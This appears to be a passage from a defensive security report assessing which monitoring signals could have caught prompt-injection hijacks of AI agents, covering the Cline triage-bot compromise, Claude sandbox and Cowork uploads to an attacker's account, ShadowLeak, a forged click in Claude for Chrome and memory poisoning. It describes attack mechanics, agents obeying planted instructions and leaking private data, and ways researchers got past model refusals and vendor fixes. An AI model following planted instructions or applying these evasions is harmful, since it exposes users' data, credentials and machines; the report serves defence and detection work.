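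The attack could cause harm at several stages. Once the bot ran the attacker's code, the attacker could take the one valuable secret on the bot's machine, a key for Anthropic's service. Cline could have deleted the poisoned cache without loss until a nightly build used it. After that, the attacker could copy the npm token, though Cline could still revoke it. Publishing the bad version put Cline's users at risk. The last step was installation, which could have done permanent damage within seconds if the added program had been more harmful than OpenClaw.

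The verdicts below treat the first installation as the moment of harm, because that is when the attack reached people outside Cline. Some signals that came early enough to protect users probably came too late to protect the token.

| Signal | Verdict | First visible | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login anomaly | In time | Release | The hijacked bot used its own access, but the release used a different credential from other recent versions |
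| Outside author | In time | 28 January | A stranger wrote the issue, which is normal for this bot |
| Instruction-like text | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody has reported whether a filter scanned issue titles |
| Private-data read | Silent | Never | The bot itself had no access to the publishing credentials |
| New destination | Unknown | Unknown | No published network record shows where the token went |
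| Private data leaving | Unknown | Unknown | No published record shows how the token left |
| Task mismatch | In time | 28 January | If the bot obeyed the issue, it installed a stranger's software, which sorting doesn't require |
| Uncited source | Silent | Never | The bot's work has no list of sources to check |
| Abnormal pattern | In time | 31 January at the latest | Nightly builds failed in a way that is very rare in normal operation |

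### Strangers' issues are the bot's job

Text from an outside author was a weak warning sign here because the bot's job was to read such text. Cline had set the bot to respond to anyone with a GitHub account, so a trigger based on this signal alone would have paused almost every useful run.

Holding the run for a maintainer's approval would have stopped the attack if the maintainer had refused. The maintainer would have had a fair chance of noticing something wrong, since the instructions were in the issue's title. But Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *GitInject* that an approval step also removes the automation people installed the bot for, and that a run is exposed again once it is approved. In September 2026 they found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that refer to the Claude tool Cline had used. Projects that regularly receive new issues would probably find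 it hard to review each run carefully.

The author's name was a slightly better clue because it imitated the name of GitHub's own automation account, with one letter changed. Software can detect lookalike names, but an attacker can easily choose a different name.

Installing software was a much clearer sign, because sorting an issue only required the bot to read it, search the code, add a label and perhaps write a comment. Khan tested the attack on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran the planted code in every attempt. The log of one test shows the command and Claude's short description of it as installing a package. A reviewer with that log and the bot's instructions could have recognised that the installation wasn't part of the bot's task, without knowing anything about the issue's author.

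A bot might need to install Cline to reproduce a reported bug. A rule that allowed this would have to check where the software came from without relying on the project's name. Snyk explains that when someone copies a GitHub repository and adds a change, the change can also be reached through the original repository's address. The issue used such an address, so the attacker's code appeared to come from Cline, much as the image address in EchoLeak appeared to belong to Teams. The check would have had to confirm that the code was on one of Cline's own branches.

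Nobody was watching the bot when it ran, so a hold would have required either an automatic refusal or a queue for a maintainer to review later. The queue would also have had to save the original text because, according to Bargury, the person who opened the issue closed it about five minutes later and changed its title to "user error". A maintainer checking the list the next morning would have seen a closed issue that seemed to need no attention. Bargury recovered the original title from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events.

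Khan recommended limiting the bot to reading files and running only the GitHub commands it needed. Cline went further, removing the bot and promising that any replacement will only be able to read, not run commands. Either limit is safer than a trigger because the bot can't install anything even if an attacker hijacks it.

### The cache and the failed builds

The attacker had to fill the cache with more than 10 GB of junk to push out the real components before replacing them. A job that sorts issues has little reason to write to the cache, and no reason to write that much, so these writes would have been an abnormal pattern. They would have appeared before any nightly build used the altered files.

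Until November 2025, GitHub removed surplus cache entries only once every 24 hours, so an attacker who flooded the cache might have had to wait a day before replacing the old entries. GitHub then began removing them immediately, which Khan says made the attack much easier. The attacker still had to wait for the nightly build, which ran at about 2 a.m. UTC. The hostile issue appeared at 3:51 a.m., so if the first attempt worked, Cline had about 22 hours to empty the cache before the next build.

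The next visible sign came between 31 January and 3 February, when a routine clean-up step in the nightly job failed several times without producing any output. Khan says this step very rarely fails in legitimate use. He recognised the failure because he had written a public demonstration tool that alters caches, and the step can fail like this when an altered cache doesn't quite fit the job. Most developers would probably have treated it as an ordinary build error and run the job again.

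This signal may also have come too late to protect the token. The step could fail in that way only after the job had loaded the altered files, and by then the attacker's code might already have been running near the credentials. The failures still came two weeks before the release, which was plenty of time to protect users. A more competent attacker might not have caused any failures.

Cline has since stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials. Builds take a little longer, but this protection doesn't depend on someone recognising a strange error in time.

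### Was the token stolen before the disclosure?

The release came eight days after Khan published the flaw, but the theft almost certainly happened earlier. Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, instead writes that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after publication, which suggests that the attacker learned of it from Khan's article.

Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes of the disclosure on 9 February and told Khan it had taken the cache out of its publishing jobs the same day. Someone who first learned of the flaw from the disclosure would have had to hijack the bot within that half hour, and a nightly build would have had to load the altered cache before Cline removed it from those jobs. On 10 February, someone was already claiming to have the credentials. Snyk's own timeline also includes the failed builds of 31 January to 3 February.

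The hostile issue that Bargury found dates from 28 January UTC (the evening of 27 January on the American east coast), well before Khan's article. Its title copied instructions that Khan had tested on 2 January in his own copy of the repository, which was public at the time. Bargury concludes that the attacker probably found the method there. In an update excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026), Khan stresses that he tested only on a copy of Cline's repository.

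The entry point remains unproven. Bargury's first post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, describes the issue as the confirmed way in, but the public records prove only that someone planted the instructions, not that the bot followed them or that the token leaked as a result. The attacker deleted the scripts, and Cline hasn't published the bot's log for that run. Cline's post-mortem explains how such an attack could work but cites no record of it happening. Khan thought the bot was the most obvious route but couldn't be sure, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) says that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen.

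There is even less evidence about who published the bad version. Bargury's report attributes with high confidence both the theft and the release to the account that opened the issue. But the working log of his AI-assisted investigation, *Claude Code transcript* (2026), gives the link to the release a low rating for lack of direct evidence, and raises the possibility that a third person had obtained the token. The published report doesn't add the missing evidence. The log also shows that an earlier draft listed Khan's test server alongside the attacker's until Bargury questioned it.

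The attacker's motive is also uncertain. Bargury thinks the account belonged to a bug bounty hunter, partly because someone had used it to attack a test repository of the software company New Relic the day before. SafeDep thinks the release looks like a demonstration. The harmless addition fits both interpretations, but a more dangerous attacker could also have made it to test whether the token worked.

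This uncertainty affects the verdicts because, if the token leaked another way, stopping the bot from installing software would not have prevented the release. The warnings Cline received about its credentials and the signs visible in the release itself would still have been useful.

### Warnings from people

People gave the clearest warnings in this case, although a person reporting a problem isn't one of the nine signals. Khan tried to reach Cline privately five times. On 1 January he used GitHub's private reporting channel and sent an email. He wrote to a developer on 8 January, to the chief executive on 18 January and to the security address again on 7 February. He received only a ticket number in reply. Meanwhile, another researcher raised the matter in Cline's Discord chat.

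The first report came almost four weeks before the hostile issue. Once Cline acted, it removed the bot in half an hour, so a prompt response would have closed the suspected route before the first known attempt to use it. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

Slow responses are common. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) searched 13,392 AI-assisted workflows for flaws of this kind and confirmed 496. Others had already reported 153 of these, which remained unfixed. The researchers chose 187 of the new flaws to report first, but 102 were in repositories with no private reporting channel. They formally reported the other 85 and had received 26 responses when they wrote the paper. Nearly all the maintainers who replied accepted or fixed the problem, which suggests that the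 main difficulty was getting someone to read the report. Cline had a private channel but didn't respond to the report it received there.

The anonymous email of 10 February was more urgent than Khan's report of a flaw that someone might use, because its sender claimed to have working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, a registry of editor extensions. Khan passed this on to Cline. The next day Cline replied that it had revoked all the old tokens and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases.

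The audit correctly found no unauthorised releases at the time, but that didn't prove the tokens no longer worked, because a thief might not have used one yet. On 9 February Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. It then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but the exposed token didn't appear on that page.

Testing the exposed token would have shown within minutes whether it still worked. Cline now requires such a test, or a match against the credential's fingerprint, whenever it replaces a credential. If it had done either on 9 February, or after the email, the thief couldn't have used that token on 17 February.

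An anonymous email can be a bluff, and if a project stopped publishing after each one, strangers could easily disrupt it. Testing a credential doesn't carry that risk, so a sensible response would be to test it at once and suspend publishing only if the test fails or nobody can tell which token the email refers to.

### StepSecurity's alert after 14 minutes

Likhith confirms that StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the bad version at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after it appeared on npm at 11:26.

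Two of the warning signs concerned the package's origin. Likhith says legitimate versions of Cline had npm provenance, a signed record linking a package to its source code and to the automated job that built it, but the bad version lacked it. The legitimate versions had also come directly from GitHub's automated system through trusted publishing, which uses short-lived credentials. Someone had instead published the bad version through an ordinary user account belonging to Cline. The third sign was a new script in the package that installed another program.

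The change of account is a login anomaly, a signal that was absent in the Slack, Copilot and GitHub MCP cases. It appeared here because the attacker was no longer working through a hijacked assistant but using a stolen credential directly, as in an ordinary account theft.

It isn't certain how long Cline had been publishing with provenance. Likhith says all earlier legitimate releases used trusted publishing, while Cline's post-mortem says that versions from 2.4.0 onwards "now include" provenance. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, compares the registry's records for the bad version with those for a nightly build that had provenance. But the number in that build's name, if read as a standard computer timestamp, corresponds to 12:17 UTC on 17 February, about 50 minutes after the bad release. The comparison therefore shows that Cline was using trusted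 publishing that day, but not that every earlier version had. The missing provenance record would be a weaker signal if Cline had only recently started publishing with provenance.

As far as Plate can tell from the records, the stolen token still worked because Cline had switched on trusted publishing without switching off the older method, which npm strongly recommends restricting. If Cline had restricted it, npm would have rejected the bad version, and a monitoring company wouldn't have had to notice it.

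The 14-minute figure comes from StepSecurity, which sells this monitoring. Endor Labs, where Plate works, and SafeDep also say their products flagged the package, but neither says when. StepSecurity's alert was a good signal, but it wasn't connected to anything that could hold the release on npm, and it had little visible effect. Cline's clean version came 7 hours and 43 minutes after the alert, and none of the companies reports whether anyone at StepSecurity contacted Cline at 11:40, when it was 3:40 a.m. in California.

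Download numbers would not have helped detect the compromise. Plate counts 418,545 downloads of Cline in the 30 days up to and including the day of the attack, or about 4,650 in an average eight-hour period, so the roughly 4,000 downloads of the bad version were normal. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. This uptick was a sign of the attack, but it could appear only after people had installed the package.

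### What a release hold would have prevented

Cline already held each production release until a maintainer approved it. But this hold was part of Cline's GitHub process, so anyone with the npm token could bypass it by publishing directly to the registry. A hold would have needed to be on npm or on users' machines to stop this attack.

If npm had held each new version for an hour, the compromised version would have become available at 12:26 UTC, 46 minutes after StepSecurity's alert. That would have been enough time for an automatic rule to extend the hold. If the rule had needed someone at Cline to respond, that person would have had to do so before 4:26 a.m. in California. Without a response, the delay would only have shortened the exposure from about eight hours to seven. That would have prevented about 500 of the 4,000 downloads, assuming an even download rate.

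A one-day hold would have ended about 16 hours after Cline responded, so it could have prevented every download, provided Cline still discovered the problem. The published accounts leave out how Cline found out, and if the first clue came from someone who found OpenClaw on their machine, the hold would have removed that clue. npm could make up for this by notifying the maintainers when the hold begins, as Google does with an unusual account recovery request. Even if Cline's developers had not seen the notice until they woke up, they would have had most of the day to cancel a version nobody there had made.

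Users can also delay adopting new package versions. StepSecurity sells a check that rejects proposed code changes that add an npm package version less than two days old. Likhith argues that most attacks of this kind are discovered within the first 24 hours. The check would have protected a project that was about to add the bad version, but not a developer who installed Cline directly on a laptop.

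Any fixed delay also holds back urgent repairs. A day's wait would have applied to Cline's clean version too, and anyone with a stolen token could use an exception for releases marked urgent. A better rule would hold only versions that lack the provenance their predecessors had, or that come from a different account. The bad version met both conditions, while the clean one came through trusted publishing and could have gone out immediately. Plate similarly proposes that users' package managers refuse a version that has lost its provenance. He notes that people can't check this by hand for the hundreds or thousands of packages their software depends on indirectly.

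Even this hold would probably have missed a package that the attacker published through the poisoned nightly job, because the package would really have come from Cline's own job and its provenance record would have looked correct. The record identifies the job and the source code, but it doesn't show that the cache was clean. To find the alteration, someone would have had to compare every file in the package with the source code, as Cline did in its audit after the attack.

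## In which hijacks would the most promising signals have stayed silent?

In most of the earlier cases, a system could have noticed a stranger's text next to private data, or private data about to go somewhere it shouldn't. Researchers have also demonstrated hijacks in which these signals are weaker, out of the victim's sight or absent. The four cases below, none of which had a known victim, are hard tests of particular signals, so they can't show how common such hijacks are.

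### The right service, the wrong account

Claude can write and run code in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. In 2025 Anthropic let the sandbox connect to the internet, by default only to a short list of approved sites. The security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that the first site on the list was Anthropic's own programming interface, which serves every customer's account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how he used it to steal data in October. The user asked Claude to summarise a document that contained planted instructions. Following them, Claude saved the user's last conversation to a file and uploaded it to Anthropic with the attacker's access key, which was in the document, so the file went to the attacker's account.

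Anthropic's office agent, Cowork, had the same weakness. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. In the demonstration, the user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property files and asked it to analyse them using a document she had uploaded. The document contained hidden instructions, and Cowork sent the attacker a loan estimate with financial figures and partial social security numbers.

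| Signal | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Login anomaly | Silent | The user's login was normal, and the unfamiliar key opened only the attacker's account |
| Outside author | Silent or in time | The verdict depends on whether the system treats an uploaded document as the user's own text |
| Instruction-like text | Unknown | Neither account mentions a filter that scanned the document |
| Private-data read | In time for Claude, silent for Cowork | The summary didn't require the last conversation, but the user had asked Cowork to analyse the property files |
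| New destination | Evaded | The approved list covered the site but not the account |
| Private data leaving | In time | The upload contained the file before it left the sandbox |
| Task mismatch | In time | Neither task required an upload to someone else's account |
| Uncited source | Silent | The user had supplied the document herself |
| Abnormal pattern | Unknown | The demonstrations had no earlier runs to compare |

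Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that the approved list was meant to protect users from this kind of theft. The EchoLeak attacker needed an approved service to relay the data, but here the approved service was the final destination. Checking the whole web address wouldn't have helped either, because every customer uploads files to the same address and only the key shows whose account will receive them.

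Rehberger suggests that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. This check is strong because it compares two accounts and doesn't depend on how an attacker words the instructions. It would also block some legitimate work, such as a developer asking Claude to test a program with her employer's key while she is logged in to her own account. In that case, Anthropic could pause the upload and tell her that the file is about to go to a different account.

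Rehberger's first attempt worked, but Claude then refused for some time, objecting especially to a readable key in the planted text. He got past this by adding a lot of harmless code. A program that searched for keys would be harder to fool this way, because it could compare each key with the user's own and ignore everything around it.

The user had little chance of noticing the theft. Cowork didn't ask for her approval, and she could see the upload only by expanding a box that showed the command. Anthropic advised users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". PromptArmor objects that this is unfair to ordinary people who aren't programmers, who are the people Cowork is meant for. Even an expert who opened the box might have read the command only after it had run.

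Anthropic, by contrast, could have seen both ends of the transfer. It might also have been able to lock the file in the attacker's account before anyone downloaded it. A victim can't do that once data reaches a server the attacker owns.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report an hour after he filed it on 25 October 2025, calling it a model safety issue outside the scope of its security programme. Five days later it confirmed that such reports were in scope. PromptArmor found that the route still worked in January. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict file access.

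### ShadowLeak and the empty company log

ChatGPT's Deep Research agent reads websites for five to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Users can also connect it to their email. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes how a single email could make the agent send out personal data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* dates the disclosure to 18 September 2025.

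In the demonstration, the user asked the agent to research that day's emails about a new employee. The agent read a genuine email containing the employee's name and home address, as well as the attacker's email. It then opened a URL that contained the name and address in encoded form.

OpenAI's servers made that request, so the web gateway, laptop monitoring software and browser rules at the user's company had nothing to inspect. The user had no visible cue either, because the leak didn't depend on displaying an image or a link. In EchoLeak, the user's own browser had at least contacted a Microsoft service.

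OpenAI's software had the new destination's address before opening it, but only OpenAI could see this signal, so an investigator at the victim company might conclude that there was no new destination. The signal was not silent, in the sense of being undetectable by anyone, and it could still have protected the victim if OpenAI had acted on it or passed it on. The table for this case therefore also lists who could have observed each signal.

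| Signal | Verdict | Who could have observed it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login anomaly | Silent | Nobody | The agent used access that the user had granted |
| Outside author | In time | The company and OpenAI | The attacker's email came from outside |
| Instruction-like text | Evaded | OpenAI | Safety mechanisms blocked early versions of the request but not the final one |
| Private-data read | Silent | Nobody | The user had asked about emails of this kind |
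| New destination | Evaded | OpenAI | The agent at first treated the address as suspicious but later opened it |
| Private data leaving | Evaded | OpenAI | The agent wouldn't send the data in plain form but sent it encoded |
| Task mismatch | Silent or in time | OpenAI | The user's request was broad enough to cover the attacker's page |
| Uncited source | Unknown | The user and OpenAI | Radware doesn't report which sources the finished report listed |
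| Abnormal pattern | Unknown | OpenAI | A demonstration has no earlier runs to compare |

Radware's researchers couldn't inspect OpenAI's controls, so the three "evaded" verdicts rest on their inferences from the agent's behaviour. In early attempts, the agent searched for the suspicious address online instead of opening it. When it did try to open the address, the request often failed, so the researchers changed the email to ask for several attempts.

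A series of refused requests to the same address would be a fairly clear abnormal pattern, but an attacker would probably do this trial and error in their own account, as Radware did. OpenAI might then see the failures before there was any victim. The victim's session might contain few failures or none, since Radware's final version succeeded in every repeated test.

The company could still have checked the email when it arrived. Radware suggests removing invisible text and suspicious formatting before an agent reads a message, but prefers to monitor whether the agent's actions match the user's goals. It was recruiting testers for its own product to protect agents.

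Its demonstration shows a difficulty with that preference, because a checker could reasonably accept a visit to the attacker's page as part of the job. The user had told the agent to check every source that could supply information about the new employee, and the attacker's email presented the page as an employee lookup service. The checker would have to apply a narrower test, such as whether a site named in a stranger's email should receive someone's home address.

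Only OpenAI could have held the request. A company that can't monitor the data an agent sends out can still limit the agent's access, for example by not connecting mailboxes to one that browses the web. Its employees would then lose reports that combine email with web research, which are much of the agent's appeal.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware and acknowledged it on 3 September. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from changing the web addresses it was given. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, from January 2026, describes how the researchers got around this by preparing an address for each letter and digit, much as in CamoLeak. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, OpenAI responded by restricting which links from emails the agent may open. Again, only OpenAI can run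 that check, because the requests start on its servers.

### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude read and act on websites where the user is logged in. It had nine ready-made tasks that a click on Anthropic's website could start, including three that read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. In July 2026 the security company Manifold Security showed that another extension in the same browser could start these tasks by imitating the click, if it had access to that website. The Hacker News (2026) inspected the code and confirmed the flaw.

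Anthropic had written the prompts, so the attacker supplied no text and a filter would have found no planted instructions, although Manifold classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection. Manifold demonstrated that the forged click worked, but no published test shows data reaching an attacker. Some tasks could do damage even if no data reached the attacker. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* describes a task that finds promotional emails and clicks their unsubscribe links. For the verdicts, harm therefore begins with the first change in the user's accounts.

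| Signal | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Login anomaly | Silent | The task ran in the user's own browser and accounts |
| Outside author | Silent | Anthropic wrote the prompt that started the task |
| Instruction-like text | Silent | There was no planted text for a filter to find |
| Private-data read | Silent or in time | The verdict depends on whether a forged click counts as the user's request |
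| New destination | Unknown | Manifold showed how a task starts, not where its output could go |
| Private data leaving | Unknown | No published test followed the data after Claude read it |
| Task mismatch | Silent or in time | Claude's actions fitted the prompt, but the user hadn't chosen it |
| Uncited source | Silent | The instructions didn't come from a retrieved text |
| Abnormal pattern | Unknown | Nobody has published a comparison with earlier runs |

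Claude would also read strangers' emails once it opened the inbox. A system might log these as text from outside authors, but those strangers had nothing to do with the attack, and the same would happen if the user had started the task herself.

As with SearchLeak's prepared link, task mismatch depends on whether the system treats the prompt as the user's request. If the system had recorded that the user asked for nothing, any action would be a mismatch, and nobody would have to judge whether reading her mail was reasonable. The signal can still be used without a user request, but only if the system records where each request came from. The same applies to a scheduled task that runs while the user is asleep, which software can compare with the instructions she gave when she set it up.

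Claude for Chrome could have detected where this request came from. Browsers mark each click as made by a person or by a script, and the forged click was correctly marked as made by a script. The extension didn't check the mark. It isn't one of the nine signals, but it was available before Claude read anything. Manifold says one extra line of code would have rejected the click.

Someone watching from outside would have found less. The researchers warned, according to TechRadar, that browser activity and network connections can look normal during such an attack. In the default mode, Claude showed an approval box before reading the mail, which should seem odd to a user who hadn't asked for anything. But Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* notes that the user might see only a brief permission prompt in an otherwise normal session. When the "Act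 without asking" setting was on, the task ran without a prompt.

Manifold found a second weakness, which would let Claude's panel open with all permission checks switched off. The user saw a red warning banner, but only after the panel had started working. No outside attacker could reach this weakness directly when Manifold reported it.

An approval isn't always evidence that a person agreed. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* describes a November 2026 finding about Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to Claude on a computer. A malicious browser extension could use Dispatch to run code on that computer, even from another machine signed in to the same account. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports that the extension could also approve prompts. If the extension was on an employee's home computer, the employer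 might see the code running on a work laptop but not the forged approval.

Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, though Weizman says other Claude features share its design. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) describes an extension that could take over AI features in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon as well as Claude.

Anthropic had already tried to fix an earlier version of the Claude for Chrome flaw, called ClaudeBleed, which the security company LayerX reported in April 2026. CyberScoop describes a partial fix on 6 May that added approval steps, which LayerX could still bypass in some scenarios. Anthropic also limited other extensions, which could previously send Claude any text, to the nine tasks. Malwarebytes notes that this did not restrict which extensions could request those tasks.

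Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. According to The Hacker News, there was still no patch on 14 July. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reports that the extension became generally available to paying users in late August, with defences against prompt injection. Defences that look for hostile text wouldn't detect a forged click.

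### Planted in one session, used in another

Many assistants keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. In October 2025 Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how an attacker could put instructions into those notes. The researchers built a travel assistant with Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for creating agents, and switched on its memory.

The user gave the assistant a link that the attacker had sent her. The page contained hidden instructions for the model that would summarise the conversation afterwards. The assistant's answer looked normal, but the summary included the instructions, and the software saved it to memory. Several days later, the user came back to book a trip. The assistant loaded its memory, made the booking correctly and sent the details to the attacker inside a web address.

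| Signal | Verdict | First visible | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login anomaly | Silent | Never | The user was in her own session both times |
| Outside author | In time | First session | The attacker's page was in the context when the model wrote the summary |
| Instruction-like text | Unknown | Unknown | Unit 42 ran the test without Amazon's filter |
| Private-data read | Silent | Never | The booking details came from the user's own request |
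| New destination | In time | Later session | The web address belonged to the attacker |
| Private data leaving | In time | Later session | The address contained the booking details before the assistant opened it |
| Task mismatch | In time | Later session | The assistant could book the trip without opening that address |
| Uncited source | Silent | Never | A booking has no list of sources to check |
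| Abnormal pattern | Unknown | Unknown | The test assistant had no earlier runs to compare |

For EchoLeak, a good trigger was the combination of text from an outside author and private data about to leave. Here the two never appeared in the same session. The attacker's page appeared in the first session, but private data left only in a later one, when the attacker's instructions looked like the assistant's own notes. A system that discards its warnings at the end of each session could not have combined the two signals.

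Starting a new session would have cleared the planted issue from the agent's context in the GitHub case, but it doesn't help here because the assistant's memory carries over. Bedrock can keep memories for up to 365 days, and the warning would have to last as long as the memory does.

Bedrock also put the memory in the part of the context with the system's instructions. A checker that trusted everything there would have found that the assistant was following instructions. It would have had to compare the action with the user's booking request to detect the mismatch.

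Even the abnormal pattern could come to look normal over time. In the ZombieAgent demonstration, Radware stored a rule in ChatGPT's memory that made it carry out the attacker's task before answering each message. If nobody noticed for a month, the leak would no longer stand out when new sessions were compared with the previous month's.

To keep memory away from outside text, OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat where it had already read a connected service such as Gmail. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then open the attacker's email. The attacker's rule had entered memory through a file that the user shared. Radware also altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice, an attack that does damage without sending any data out. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, almost three months after Radware's report.

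A safeguard can stop working partway through a conversation. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Google's Gemini generally avoided using sensitive tools while reading outside text, but could still save false memories when the user sent a later message.

### What a record of origin would add

If the software stored the origin of each memory, it could raise the outside-author signal again whenever the assistant loaded a note based on a stranger's page. When the travel assistant then tried to send booking details to an unfamiliar address, both conditions would be met in the same session, and a trigger could hold the request.

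Summaries can make it hard to tell where information came from. In Unit 42's test, the model combined the user's messages and the attacker's page into one text, and the wording did not reliably show which part came from which source. The software could label the entire summary as outside text, but a travel assistant reads websites all the time, so most of its memory would soon have that label. It could instead build memories only from what the user wrote. This would have kept out the attacker's instructions, because the attacker controlled only the page and no other part of the summariser's input. But the assistant would also lose the hotel prices it had found online, unless the user had repeated them.

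Any such record also has to cover every channel through which an agent's memory gets written. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four and warns that a single hostile entry can influence the agent for a long time.

Another proposal is to sign memories, but a signature may not show where a memory's content came from. Adversa AI lists a method that reduces the success of unsigned attacks to zero. In Unit 42's test, however, the assistant's own software saved the instructions and would presumably have signed them too. Adversa AI also lists a method that seems closer to what the travel assistant needed. It ties a memory's authority to its origin, and no attacks that tried to disguise that origin are listed as succeeding.

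The problem also affects newer models. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested planted documents, web pages and code repositories, and found that false memories were stored up to 99.8 per cent of the time on GPT-5.5. Once stored, they led to the actions the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 per cent of evaluations, depending on the model. Outside the laboratory, Automation Switch reports that Microsoft counted 50 distinct memory-poisoning attempts from 31 companies over 60 days in early 2026. The count doesn't show how many of these attempts caused harm.

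Vendors have often treated planted memories as less urgent than data theft. OpenAI closed Rehberger's May 2024 report about planted memories as a model safety issue, the same reason Anthropic later gave for closing his report on uploads. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* reports that after he demonstrated continuous theft of conversations, OpenAI blocked the route by which the data left, but a web page could still plant a memory. Rehberger advised users to review their stored memories regularly, which could let them notice a strange entry before it did harm.

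Amazon told Unit 42 that customers could easily reduce the risk by switching on Bedrock's protections, especially its filter for prompt attacks. Unit 42 agrees that these protections can stop the attack it demonstrated, and doesn't consider the attack a flaw in Bedrock, but it reports no test with the filter on.

Bedrock can also log every prompt and response, and its trace feature shows when an agent uses its memory. A company that discovered the leak could search those records for the session in which the instructions first entered memory. If each memory were also labeled with its source, the company could find and delete everything else the assistant had stored from the same page.

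## How often would the same signals fire on ordinary work?

A signal that appears in every hijack is still a poor trigger if it also appears often in ordinary work. Suppose a company's assistants take 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them hijacked, and outsiders' text is in the context for all 10 and for 30 per cent of the rest. A trigger based on that signal alone would hold about 30,000 ordinary actions a day to stop the 10 hijacked ones.

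The table compares two better triggers for the same company, again with invented numbers. The broad trigger fires on one fairly good signal, while the narrow trigger fires only on a combination of signals.

| | Broad trigger | Narrow trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hijacked actions caught | 90% | 60% |
| Share of honest actions held | 1% | 0.02% |
| True holds a day | 9 | 6 |
| False holds a day | About 1,000 | About 20 |
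| Holds that are real | 1 in 112 | About 1 in 4 |
| Review time at one minute per hold | Almost 17 hours | 26 minutes |

The broad trigger catches three more hijacks a day than the narrow one, but only if someone reads a thousand harmless requests carefully enough to notice the nine hijacks among them. The narrow trigger is much easier to review, but it lets four hijacks through, so the company would need other protection as well.

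Combining two signals cuts false alarms this sharply only if honest work rarely sets off both together. Suppose the company adds to the broad trigger a second signal that appears in two-thirds of hijacks and 2 per cent of honest actions. If the two are independent, the combination catches 60 per cent of hijacks and holds 0.02 per cent of honest actions, as in the table. But two signals may well appear together in honest work, such as preparing for a client meeting. If half of the honest actions that set off the broad trigger also showed the second signal, the combination would hold 500 honest actions a day instead of 20.

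Rates per action also understate how often false alarms interrupt a whole task. If false alarms are independent, an agent that takes 50 actions has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false hold under the broad trigger, and about 1 per cent under the narrow one.

The least certain number in the example is the 10 hijacks. It can't be estimated from the public cases because people rarely write up failed attacks. If there were only one hijack a day, the broad trigger would produce more than 1,000 false holds for each hijack it caught.

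### Instructions to AI on the public web

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for real attacks in the form of instructions planted in web pages. The search covered Common Crawl, a public web archive whose monthly snapshots each contain 2 to 3 billion pages. Software first picked out pages with well-known injection phrases. Google's Gemini model then judged the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the page around it, and people checked the results.

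The later steps were necessary because most of the passages a simple search finds are harmless. Many came from research papers, blog posts and security articles that quote injections to explain them. The genuine instructions to AI were often harmless too. Some were pranks that asked an assistant to change its tone, and others asked it to add useful context to a summary or to stay off the site. Businesses also tried to get assistants to recommend them over their rivals.

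Google found a small number of attempts to steal data, and several pages that tried to make an assistant delete files on its user's machine. It thought these simple attempts were unlikely to work, and most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. The number of malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The archive leaves out most social media, and a web crawl can't cover private email, which carried the EchoLeak and ShadowLeak attacks.

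Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, uses more alarming language, describing planted instructions as "actively weaponized", and reports attempts to delete databases, force purchases and promote a phishing site. Unit 42 grades severity by what the planted text tells an AI to do, so a single line on a website telling an AI to delete its database counts as critical whether or not any AI obeys. One scam advertisement contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack got past an ad checker in actual use.

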